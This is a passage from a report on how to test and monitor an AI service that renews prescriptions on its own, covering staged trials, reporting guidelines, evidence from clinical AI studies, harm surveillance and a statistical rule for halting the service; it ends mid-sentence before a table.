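Researchers can check whether a trial is missing harms by comparing its usual care arm with outside data. If the trial recorded a serious harm in 0.5% of patients in that arm, but insurance records for similar people suggested 2%, it would probably be missing most of the serious harms. In drug trials, a placebo arm provides a more direct check. A trial of blood thinner renewals can't have one, because that would mean taking patients off drugs they need.

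### Studies that come before the trial

A randomized trial of an untested AI would expose thousands of people to problems that a smaller study could have found. The company should therefore work through a sequence:

1. **Retrospective test.** The AI decides old requests for which the researchers know what happened to the patient. This is quick and harmless, but the AI can't ask a patient from two years ago a new question.
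2. **Silent running.** The AI handles live requests beside the doctors, who don't see its decisions. Each patient gets whatever the doctor decides. This tests the AI on real patients and blurred photographs, but can't show what would happen if its decisions took effect.
3. **Small supervised study.** The AI's recommendations now count, but a doctor approves each one. The researchers look for practical problems and estimate how common harm and crossover will be, which they need to know to choose the size of the trial.
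4. **Randomized trial.** The AI prescribes alone in one arm, and the researchers compare patient outcomes.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar sequence, with monitoring after the trial as a fifth phase. It would let low-risk tools skip the trials if they were stable and had already performed well in outside tests, but would require trials for novel or high-risk tools. A renewal service might reasonably use the exception for hay fever tablets, but not for rivaroxaban.

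An AI that detects eye disease in people with diabetes shows why the middle steps matter. It matched specialists on old images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections disrupted the nurses' work and the system rejected images or timed out. Doctronic's AI depends on photographs that patients take at home, so it could have similar trouble.

Utah's pilot started at the third step. The state could still add silent running for each new group of medicines. For the most dangerous drugs, silent running would cost little compared with the trial.

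### What the researchers should report

Three guidelines cover how to report these studies. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies in real clinics. Researchers who follow it report the AI's version, how the AI fitted into the clinic's work, when and why users departed from its advice, any errors and harm, and every change to the system during the study. It was designed for AI that supports clinicians, so it suits the supervised study better than a trial in which the AI prescribes alone.

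SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's protocol, the plan researchers write beforehand, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they write afterward. Both date from 2020 and add AI-specific items to general guidelines that have since changed. A trial starting now should use SPIRIT-AI with *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) for its protocol, and CONSORT-AI with *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) for its report.

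*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out the 15 SPIRIT-AI items, which include the AI's version, the earlier evidence for it, the quality of input it needs, and how the researchers will look for its errors. For renewals, the protocol would have to state what happens when a photograph is unreadable or a creatinine result is missing. This can affect the trial's result, because the arms are no longer comparable if the researchers drop patients with unreadable photographs from the AI arms but keep similar patients in usual care.

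*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera et al., 2020) lists the 14 items of CONSORT-AI. They require researchers to report which version of the AI the trial used, whether that version changed, how they handled poor or missing input, how people worked with the AI, and what an analysis of its errors found. If nobody analyzed the errors, the researchers must explain why.

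Many trials leave out this information. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* found a median compliance of 90% across 65 trials, but many did not state the AI's version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked reports of 73 trials of generative AI, nearly all of them involving language models. Only 23% of the reports fully identified the version, and none fully explained how the researchers handled poor or missing input. A report had to cover every part of an item to count, and eight did partly cover input problems. Half of the trials had 100 participants or fewer, far below the 3,070 per arm that a renewal trial would need.

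CONSORT-AI also omits some details that matter for language models. Ko and colleagues want reports to include the developer's standing instructions to the model, the date of use, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures. When the cases included physical examination findings, the accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100% at the lowest temperature to 89.4% at a temperature of 1. Two trials of the same model could therefore test systems that behave quite differently.

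### When the model changes during the trial

Fosset and colleagues point out that a trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the AI model may be out of date. A renewal trial with a year and a half of enrollment and a year of follow-up could easily outlast several versions of Doctronic's AI.

The trial's results could still be useful after a better model replaces the one tested. Much of the danger in prescription renewals comes from facts the AI never receives, such as a creatinine result, and the new model wouldn't receive them either. If patients did badly because nobody measured their blood pressure, replacing the model wouldn't help.

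A platform trial can test new versions as they appear. Under one master protocol, new versions join as arms and old ones leave according to rules fixed in advance, while the comparison arms continue. Each version needs enough patients of its own, however. If a new version replaced the old one halfway through the smaller trial, each would have about 1,535 patients. With an equal number of comparison patients from the same months, the trial could support a margin of about 1.4 points for each version, rather than one point.

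The protocol can also limit which updates are allowed during the trial. Fosset and colleagues propose that it specify which parts of the AI may change, how to record each version, what checks to run before and after an update, when to pause or return to an earlier version, and who is responsible. In their example, an AI that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, becomes less reliable in patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off its alerts for those patients, finds the cause, makes a small correction that the protocol allows, and runs the new version silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on.

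For a renewal service, the plan might allow a stricter rule about when to refer patients but treat a new language model as a new arm. Fosset and colleagues, who wrote about AI that produces risk scores, consider their framework necessary but not sufficient for language models. Ko and colleagues note that suppliers of commercial models often update them without public notice, so a company that rents its model would need a version that the supplier agreed not to change.

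Some updates are so small that the old results still apply. If the new version would treat 99.8% of patients over the year exactly as the old one did, it can raise the share of patients harmed by at most 0.2 percentage points, because only the other 0.2% could be affected. The company could estimate how many patients would be treated differently by running the new version silently on live requests, although this might underestimate the number if the new version would have asked patients different questions. If the new version treated 5% of patients differently, the limit would be 5 points, which is too loose to be useful, so the company should add that version to the trial as a new arm.

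## What existing trials have found

No known published trial has compared patients whose prescriptions an AI renewed alone with patients whose renewals a doctor approved first. The nearest evidence comes from trials of software that chose a drug, set insulin doses, read eye photographs, interviewed patients or checked a clinician's notes. In most of these trials, a clinician still made the final decision.

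### An immunosuppressant chosen by an algorithm

LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, a Chinese study of an algorithm called daGOAT. Chen, Cao and colleagues published the study in September 2025 under a title that begins "Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug."

The patients had received blood stem cells from a half-matched donor. After such a transplant, the donor's immune cells may attack the patient's body. This is called graft-versus-host disease, and severe cases can be fatal. Ruxolitinib, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can help prevent it. But the drug also lowers blood counts and makes infections more likely, which is a good reason to give it only to patients at higher risk.

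daGOAT isn't a language model and doesn't talk to anyone. It estimates each patient's risk from hospital data and updates the estimate daily. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, tested how well it ranked patients. At its best, it gave the higher score to a patient who was about to develop severe disease, rather than to one who wasn't, at least 78% of the time. (A coin toss would manage 50%.) In the later trial it tracked more than 140 variables per patient, according to Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*.

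The algorithm had only three options. According to a copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah (2022), high-risk patients were to take 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, moderate-risk patients 2.5 mg twice a day, and low-risk patients only the usual preventive treatment. The record lists 115 patients at one hospital in Tianjin, all in a single arm. The main outcome was a patient outcome rather than a surrogate measure. It was severe graft-versus-host disease within 100 days of the transplant, with two or three physicians confirming each case from the medical records.

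The word "autonomous" in the title needs qualification, though. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of the daGOAT team, calls this kind of system conditionally autonomous. The AI fills in the prescription, and the physician can accept, change or veto it. In Utah's terms, that is much closer to review before issue than to autonomous prescribing.

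Most physicians and patients agreed to let daGOAT prescribe, and Zhang and colleagues describe compliance as high. This shows that a hospital can build such a system into its routine, although some of the acceptance may be deference to the AI, as with Utah's agreement rates. Chen and Gale write that physicians still have to ratify whatever the AI recommends, and that this takes more skill when the decision is more complex.

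The trial had only one arm, so it also can't separate the algorithm's effect from the drug's. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis* pooled studies of transplant patients who took ruxolitinib preventively, and about 2.9% of the patients developed severe acute graft-versus-host disease. A low rate among daGOAT's patients might therefore mean only that ruxolitinib works, regardless of how the decision to give it is made.

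A randomized trial of 438 patients is meant to follow, with a planned start in June 2026 and completion of the main outcome at the end of 2027, according to the registry record on Syfrah (2026). Half-matched transplant patients in one group will get ruxolitinib if daGOAT rates their risk as moderate or high, while the control group will get standard prevention without ruxolitinib.

The daGOAT trial will test whether using the algorithm and ruxolitinib together is better than using neither. If it is, the trial still won't show whether daGOAT chose the right patients, because giving ruxolitinib to everyone might have worked just as well. To find out, the researchers would need another group in which doctors decided who got the drug.

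LaRocco and colleagues' claim that daGOAT is unique is reasonable if prescribing means deciding whether a patient should get a drug. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), also from the daGOAT team, similarly found that most prospective trials of autonomous AI had tested uses such as image-based diagnosis and chatbots instead of prescribing. But if prescribing includes setting the dose, software had been doing it for years, with far less supervision.

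### Insulin doses that no doctor approves

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to take it every day. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. A doctor prescribes the insulin and the device but doesn't approve the individual doses.

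Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to six months with either a system that adjusts insulin automatically or a sensor and an ordinary pump. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of having too little insulin.

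The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested a device that automated even more of the decisions. Users entered their body weight at the start and gave a rough size for each meal, and the device calculated every dose. After 13 weeks, average glycated hemoglobin, a blood measure of glucose over the previous few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among the 219 people using the device. It stayed at 7.7% among the 107 who continued their usual care.

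Researchers have since tested automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes, which is far more common than type 1. Kudva and colleagues (2025) randomized 319 adults who used insulin. After 13 weeks, glycated hemoglobin had fallen by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and 0.3 points without it.

Software can also adjust insulin that patients inject themselves. Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) studied 181 people with type 2 diabetes, all of whom had support from health professionals. Of these, 93 also used a handheld device that recommended each dose and changed its recommendations as glucose readings came in, while the other 88 did not. Over six months, glycated hemoglobin fell by 1.0 percentage points with the device and 0.3 without it, and episodes of low glucose were about equally common in both groups.

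In a much smaller trial by Nayak and colleagues (2023), 16 people with type 2 diabetes used a voice assistant at home. They told it their morning glucose and how much insulin they had taken, and it told them what dose to take next, following a protocol their clinician had chosen. Half of them reached a suitable dose within 15 days. Fewer than half of the 16 people in the comparison group had done so when the trial ended after eight weeks. Of these trials, this is the closest to an AI that interviews patients at home and acts on their answers, but patients reported only two numbers, and fixed rules determined the dose.

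These results are good evidence that software can safely manage a dangerous drug without a doctor approving each decision. This works because glucose readings reveal a wrong dose almost immediately. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so the 112 people in the automated group of Brown and colleagues' trial could have supplied nearly 6 million readings in six months. If a dose is too large, glucose starts to fall, the algorithm cuts the insulin, and an alarm prompts the patient to eat.

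Frequent readings also make trials much easier to run. Everyone in an insulin trial has a glucose level that is either in range or not, so 168 people were enough to detect an improvement of about 11 percentage points. A trial measuring a serious harm that affects 2% of patients needs thousands of people.

Most medicines provide no such feedback. The man taking too much rivaroxaban has no sensor to show the excess. The first sign may be a bleed, and if he doesn't bleed, nobody learns that the dose was wrong.

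Even in insulin trials, the worst harms are too rare to compare precisely. The 13-week bionic pancreas trial produced millions of glucose readings, but only roughly 10 severe episodes of low glucose with the device and 3 with usual care. Because the groups differed in size, those counts correspond to rates of 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. The difference in rates could easily be chance, so the trial didn't establish whether the device made this most dangerous outcome more or less common.

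Software has also helped set doses of warfarin, an older blood thinner whose effect is measured with a regular blood test. Poller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned more than 13,000 patients to have their doses set with a computer program or by experienced clinic staff. They found no significant overall difference in bleeds, clots and other clinical events. The trial had the size and outcomes that a renewal trial needs. But Doctronic's formulary has newer blood thinners, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, and patients taking these don't normally have this kind of test.

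A renewal service could collect some feedback itself. If it required a week of home blood pressure readings before each lisinopril renewal, the readings would at least show whether the drug was working, though they wouldn't detect high potassium.

### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor's interpretation. The system reads photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

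Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) ran the pivotal trial of an AI that detects diabetic retinopathy, enrolling 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff at the sites photographed patients' retinas for the AI, and a specialist reading center judged the same patients from more detailed images. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the AI detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance.

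The trial measured diagnostic accuracy and didn't follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. That was defensible for this kind of decision, because doctors already knew that treating the disease works and could check the AI's answer against better images of the same eye. Doctors reviewing a lisinopril renewal have no comparable reference to check the decision against.

Prescribing mistakes can also cause harm sooner. The screening AI missed about one in eight patients with the disease, which is tolerable if they are screened again a year later, since the damage usually develops slowly. But if an AI wrongly approves a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, the harm can begin with the next tablet.

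Wolf and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the AI got more people examined. They randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group.

This is the best support for part of Doctronic's case, that a convenient automated service can reach people who would otherwise get nothing. But reaching them depends on the equipment working, as the Thai clinics found with a similar AI.

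### A chatbot with a doctor watching

AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, is much closer to what Doctronic has built. It runs on a general language model and interviews patients by text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025, up to five days before each patient's urgent care appointment. It told patients what might be wrong with them, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary.

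Another physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing and could interrupt if the patient seemed at risk or distressed, or asked to stop. Nobody had to stop a conversation. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of conversations that such a supervisor would stop is about 3%. The team switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because the first was running slowly. Counted separately, each model has an upper limit of about 6%.

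No stops didn't mean that the doctors had nothing to add. On three occasions the supervisor spoke to the patient about something in the conversation:

- to ask about symptoms that might have pointed to an emergency, which turned out not to be one
- to explain when the patient should seek emergency care
- to correct AMIE's statement that an operation the patient had already had was still in the future

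None of these is alarming, but an unsupervised patient would have had to notice the wrong date or think of the missing question. The supervisor also talked to every patient after the chat to clear up any errors, so the study couldn't show what patients would have done with AMIE's answers alone.

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. Of the 98 patients who had completed both the chat and the appointment, AMIE's list included the right diagnosis for 88, and its first choice was right for 55. Physicians who weren't told which plan came from the AI rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians. (The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.)

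This was a better comparison than Doctronic's urgent care study, because the researchers put both sets of plans into the same format and checked how well the raters could tell them apart. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine patients and read their records as well as AMIE's summary, which makes AMIE's results more impressive. But Brodeur and colleagues used AMIE's treatment plans only for research and didn't show them to patients or clinicians, so no patient took or stopped a medicine because of them.

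AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, but it wasn't associated with whether its diagnosis was right. If an AI prescriber behaved the same way, referring the cases in which it was least confident would be little better than referring cases at random. Renewing prescriptions is a different task and newer models may do better, so a company would have to test this with its own system.

The patients were also lower-risk than those an open service would get. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care, and it required patients to use a computer rather than a phone. Two people still had to leave partway through because their real concerns, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, differed from the reasons recorded for their visits. A renewal service can also expect some patients to have concerns other than the one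 recorded.

### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

The largest of the language model studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients without a doctor present. AI Consult, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem.

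Michigan Public (2026) described a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest through her stethoscope. She credits the AI tool with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The visit illustrates how the AI and the clinician can help each other, because an AI working only from a parent's typed answers would not have had information about the sound.

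An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), covered about 40,000 visits. There were 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025). The next step was to find out whether patients had better outcomes.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14. A panel of family physicians then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an unsuitable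 prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment turned a slightly worse result for the AI into a slightly better one, possibly because clinics' patients were split unevenly between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failures were more common at clinics that contributed more patients to the AI group, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. Either way, the trial didn't show that the AI prevented treatment failures.

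When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the officers' treatment plans were 71% higher with AI Consult, and ratings of diagnoses and notes improved by similar amounts. However, patient outcomes did not detectably improve. Utah's agreement rates are also ratings of decisions rather than measures of patient outcomes.

The gap could have ordinary explanations. Many of the illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, two weeks is a short time, and Penda already had high standards. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

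Rare harms were even harder to compare. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to the hospital. The adjusted odds of these outcomes could have been from 70% lower to 94% higher with the AI. Detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

The University of Birmingham called the tool safe in its announcement of the results, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. An independent review linked none of the serious events to the AI, and Agweyu and colleagues also call the tool safe in their abstract. But they warn that finding no difference isn't evidence that the two methods are equally safe, partly because they hadn't set a non-inferiority margin in advance.

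The officers kept control of every decision. A panel examined 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the AI's advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these 1,000 choices were unjustified.

That last number gives some support to people who doubt that human review adds much safety. When most of the advice is good and clinicians often set it aside for poor reasons, giving the AI more authority might help some patients. But in the 42 bad cases, only the officer could stop the advice from becoming treatment. These numbers can't provide an error rate for an AI working alone, because the panel looked only at red alerts and the AI was reading notes by someone who had just seen the patient.

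### What carries over to unreviewed prescribing

The daGOAT, AMIE and Penda results don't show how safe an AI is when it works alone, because in each case a clinician could correct the AI before treatment began. The Penda trial compared clinicians who had AI help with clinicians who didn't, so neither group resembles the AI-alone arm of a renewal trial.

The software did act alone in the insulin and eye screening trials, but it was a different kind of software doing a different job. An insulin algorithm receives a glucose reading every five minutes and can correct its last dose with the next one. To renew prescriptions safely, a language model has to decide what to ask, interpret the answer and recognize when information is missing, and the insulin trials tested none of these skills. It also may not hear from the patient again for 90 days.

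The patients also differed from people who renew blood thinners and heart medicines, who are typically older, have several long-term illnesses and take several drugs at once. Most patients in Penda's main analysis had infections or fevers, and only 136 of the 9,347 were over 55. Newer models have also replaced the versions of GPT-4o and Gemini in these studies, so the studies probably understate what a current AI can do.

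The table starts with the studies in which the software had the most independence.

| Study | Who had the last word | What it supports | Why it can't justify unreviewed renewals by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | The software, for each dose | Software can manage a dangerous drug when frequent readings expose its mistakes | Most medicines have no such readings |
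| Insulin advice at home | The software recommended doses, and patients injected them | Automated advice can improve glucose control between visits | The software worked from glucose readings and narrow rules, with clinicians still involved |
| Eye screening | The software, for the referral decision | AI can decide accurately who needs a specialist, and more people get examined | It prescribed nothing, and better images could check its answers |
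| daGOAT | A physician, who could change or veto the prescription | Doctors and patients will accept an AI's choice of drug in a closely monitored hospital setting | A physician could stop each prescription, and there was no comparison group |
| AMIE | The patient's clinician, with another physician watching the chat | A language model can take a useful history under live supervision | No patient received its treatment plans |
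| Penda Health | The clinical officer | AI advice can improve notes and treatment plans | Patient outcomes didn't clearly improve, and the AI never treated anyone alone |

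## How to detect harm after review ends

Once doctors stop approving renewals beforehand, the best evidence of the AI's safety is what happens to its patients, but the company may never find out. Suppose the man taking too much rivaroxaban has a stomach bleed. Doctors at the nearest hospital stop the bleeding, change his medicine and write to his regular doctor. They have no reason to contact Doctronic, so the company knows only that he stopped using its service.

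A bleed is hard to miss, but other harms are easier to miss. Lisinopril gives some people a dry cough, and a patient may stop taking the tablets because of it without telling anyone, then have a stroke two years later. An older patient may blame dizziness on age when the cause is a blood pressure tablet. If the woman with the potassium supplement died suddenly at home, her death certificate might mention only heart disease.

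The company receives a report of harm only if somebody suspects the medicine, reports the harm, and sends that report to the company. If people suspect the medicine in half of all cases of harm, report a quarter of those, and send half of those reports to the company, it hears about 1 harm in 16.

### Waiting for reports or looking for harm

Waiting for people to report harm is called passive surveillance. In active surveillance, someone checks on every patient in a defined group. For a renewal service, that would mean searching pharmacy, hospital and death records, and contacting each patient both while the renewed supply lasts and after it ends.

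| What happens to the patient | Would the company hear without asking? | Where active surveillance could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital treats a bleed | Only if the patient or hospital reports it | Hospital records |
| The patient quietly stops the tablets | Probably not | A gap in pharmacy records, then a phone call |
| The patient blames a side effect on age | No | Specific questions in a phone call |
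| The patient dies at home | Only if the family reports it | Death records |
| The AI refers the patient, who never sees a doctor and runs out | Probably not | A gap in pharmacy records |

Doctronic is well placed to track patients after a renewal because it has verified their identities, which makes it easier to match records, and already searches Surescripts at every renewal. Searching again once the supply should have run out would show whether the patient was still getting the medicine from anyone.

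Active surveillance also has gaps. Insurance records can arrive months late, people move away, and a missing refill may only mean that the patient had tablets left over. Patients who don't answer the phone may be in the hospital, so the company should report how many patients it lost track of instead of counting them as unharmed. Privacy also limits what companies can send the state, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies' reports to it are not for sending identifiable patient records. With patients' consent, a university could match the records and give the state only the totals.

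This effort is worthwhile because passive surveillance misses most harm. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Among serious reactions, 80% went unreported in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

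Even severe, obvious drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which makes large areas of skin die and peel away, is usually caused by a drug and is often fatal. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes over six years, but its national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of them. In an Australian hospital study cited in the same review, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, so reporting rates can vary widely between places.

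These numbers come from general drug reporting, and no one has measured the equivalent for an AI renewal service. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and notes that it may vary by drug. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* explains that patients also often don't know how to report a reaction. Doctronic's patients have an advantage because the company must tell them before each renewal that they can complain to the state and how to do so.

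### What "becomes aware" leaves out

Besides monthly reports, Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to disclose user complaints and any adverse health outcome resulting from an AI renewal "of which [Doctronic] becomes aware." This is a sensible minimum because it prohibits the company from hiding harm it knows about, but it doesn't require the company to look for harm.

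The clause can miss several kinds of harm:

- **Harm nobody mentions to the company**, like the bleed treated at another hospital.
- **Harm the company blames on something else.** The outcome has to result from the renewal, and Doctronic makes the first judgment about that.
- **Harm from not renewing.** If the AI turns a patient away and he has a stroke after running out of tablets, no renewal caused it. The American College of Physicians warned the medical board's chair that wrongly interrupting treatment can cause serious harm, just as wrongly continuing it can.
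- **Harm that appears late.** The company's final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. A patient who received a 90-day supply on the last day would still have 60 days of tablets left.

The clause also sets no deadline for reporting a serious harm, and it discourages companies from looking for harms. A company that phones every patient will have more harms to disclose than one that never asks, so the more careful company will look more dangerous. The state could prevent this by requiring every company to follow up with its patients in the same way.

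Other parts of the contract come closer to active surveillance. Doctronic must have an effective plan to monitor known and unknown risks, and its proposal describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. However, the contract doesn't specify where the outcomes would come from. It describes real-time monitoring in detail, but that monitoring examines the AI's conversations with patients, which can be free of errors even when a patient later bleeds.

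Under Utah's general procedure for healthcare pilots, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies report adverse events every month. Their annual reports might also measure benefits, such as fewer emergency room visits. A company that can count emergency visits to show a benefit can use the same records to look for harm.

### What a lack of reports shows

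When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, it had received only two monthly reports, and doctors were still approving every renewal. Suppose it made the same statement after review ended.

If people report 6% of harms, the chance of hearing nothing about k harms is

0.94^k

If each serious harm has a 6% chance of being reported, independently of the others, the chance that the state receives no reports is 94% after one patient is harmed and about 54% after ten are.

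Under-reporting also weakens the rule of three. If people report a share s of the harms, then n renewals without a report give an upper limit of

3 ÷ (s × n)

If people report only 6% of harms, a lack of reports after 1,000 renewals would rule out only harm rates above 5%, or 50 patients in every 1,000. If people reported every harm, the limit would be 0.3%.

The true reporting share in Utah could well be higher than 6%. The pilot is famous, its patients know they are using something new, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a Doctronic doctor. But that advantage may not last. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a study of reports to the FDA, describes how publicity about a harm brings in more reports of it, and how reports tend to rise soon after a drug goes on sale and then decline. If complaints about AI renewals fell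 in the second year, the AI might be safer, or people might have lost interest in reporting.

The state could measure what share of serious harms the company hears about. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared reactions reported spontaneously per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found by active surveillance per 10,000 doses used. Utah could make a similar comparison by closely following 2,000 randomly chosen patients. If that turned up 10 serious harms and the company already knew about 2 of them, its passive reporting system would be finding roughly one in five. An estimate based on only 10 harms would be rough, but much better than assuming the company hears about all of them.

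### What a useful record contains

A count of harms means little without a denominator, the number of patients who could have been harmed. Four serious bleeds among 200 rivaroxaban renewals would be alarming, but four among 4,000 might be fewer than usual. *From model failure to system harm* found no single denominator-based estimate of AI-related harm in the literature. The FDA's MAUDE database, which collects reports about medical devices, doesn't record how many times a device was used, so *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* couldn't calculate complication rates or compare the safety of rival devices.

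A renewal service knows how many prescriptions it has issued, so it should report that number as the denominator for harm rates, both for each drug and for groups such as patients over 80, people with kidney disease and people who used the service in Spanish. It should also count days of treatment. If it switched from 30-day to 90-day supplies, harms per renewal could roughly triple even if the risk per day stayed the same.

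Each harm needs a severity grade, so that a hundred upset stomachs don't obscure one brain bleed. A simple scale might run from symptoms that needed no treatment, through a doctor's visit and a hospital admission, to permanent injury or death.

The record should also include near misses, such as a wrong renewal that a pharmacist stops before the patient takes a tablet. Near misses are probably more common than injuries and can expose the same faults. Yet in one set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, described in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% involved actual harm and only 4% near misses, probably because people seldom report a mistake that hurt nobody. Doctronic's contract includes a count of how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, and somebody should also read those cases to find out why.

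Joining a national database wouldn't solve these problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. The reports omitted the main risks specific to AI, such as training data that don't represent the patients. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that device classifications lacked codes for AI, so finding the relevant reports was laborious.

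Reviewers from outside the company should then judge separately whether the medicine caused each harm and whether a careful prescriber would have renewed the prescription. A cough from lisinopril is a reaction to the drug, but it isn't the AI's mistake if the patient had no cough before the renewal. The bleed on rivaroxaban should count against the service, even though the AI followed its rules, because a prescriber who obtained the August creatinine result would have lowered the dose.

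Case-by-case review works poorly for harms that are common even with careful prescribing. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 patients on blood thinners normally have a serious bleed during a 90-day supply. If the AI raises that to 9, no reviewer can pick out the three extra patients because their bleeds look like all the others, so finding the increase requires a comparison group.

A service can keep a comparison group by having doctors continue to approve each renewal for a random 10% of patients after review ends for everyone else. In a service with 50,000 patients, that group would have 5,000. If bleeding rates were 6 per 1,000 with review and 9 per 1,000 without it, the difference would be statistically significant about 7 times in 10. The reviewed group would also show changes unrelated to the AI, such as a rise in hospital admissions among people with kidney disease during a hot summer.

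### A rule for when to halt

A sequential probability ratio test updates a score after every renewal, and the state acts when the score reaches a level set in advance. This avoids waiting for an annual review, which could let a dangerous service run for months. It also avoids checking the numbers every week and halting the service whenever they seem high, which would eventually halt a safe service by chance.

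Suppose the state considers a service acceptable if it seriously harms 1 patient per 1,000 renewals and unacceptable if it harms 3. Only harms that the outside reviewers attribute to the renewal decision count. The score measures how much better the data fit the higher rate. After n renewals with k harms, it is

k × ln(0.003 ÷ 0.001) + (n − k) × ln(0.997 ÷ 0.999)

Each harm adds about 1.1, and each harmless renewal subtracts about 0.002, so it takes roughly 550 harmless renewals to cancel one harm.

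The state also has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. Say it accepts a 5% chance of halting a service whose true rate is 1 per 1,000, and wants an 80% chance of halting one whose true rate is 3. The test halts the service when the score reaches

ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.77

and passes it when the score falls to

ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −1.56

In terms of harms and renewals, the rule looks like this:

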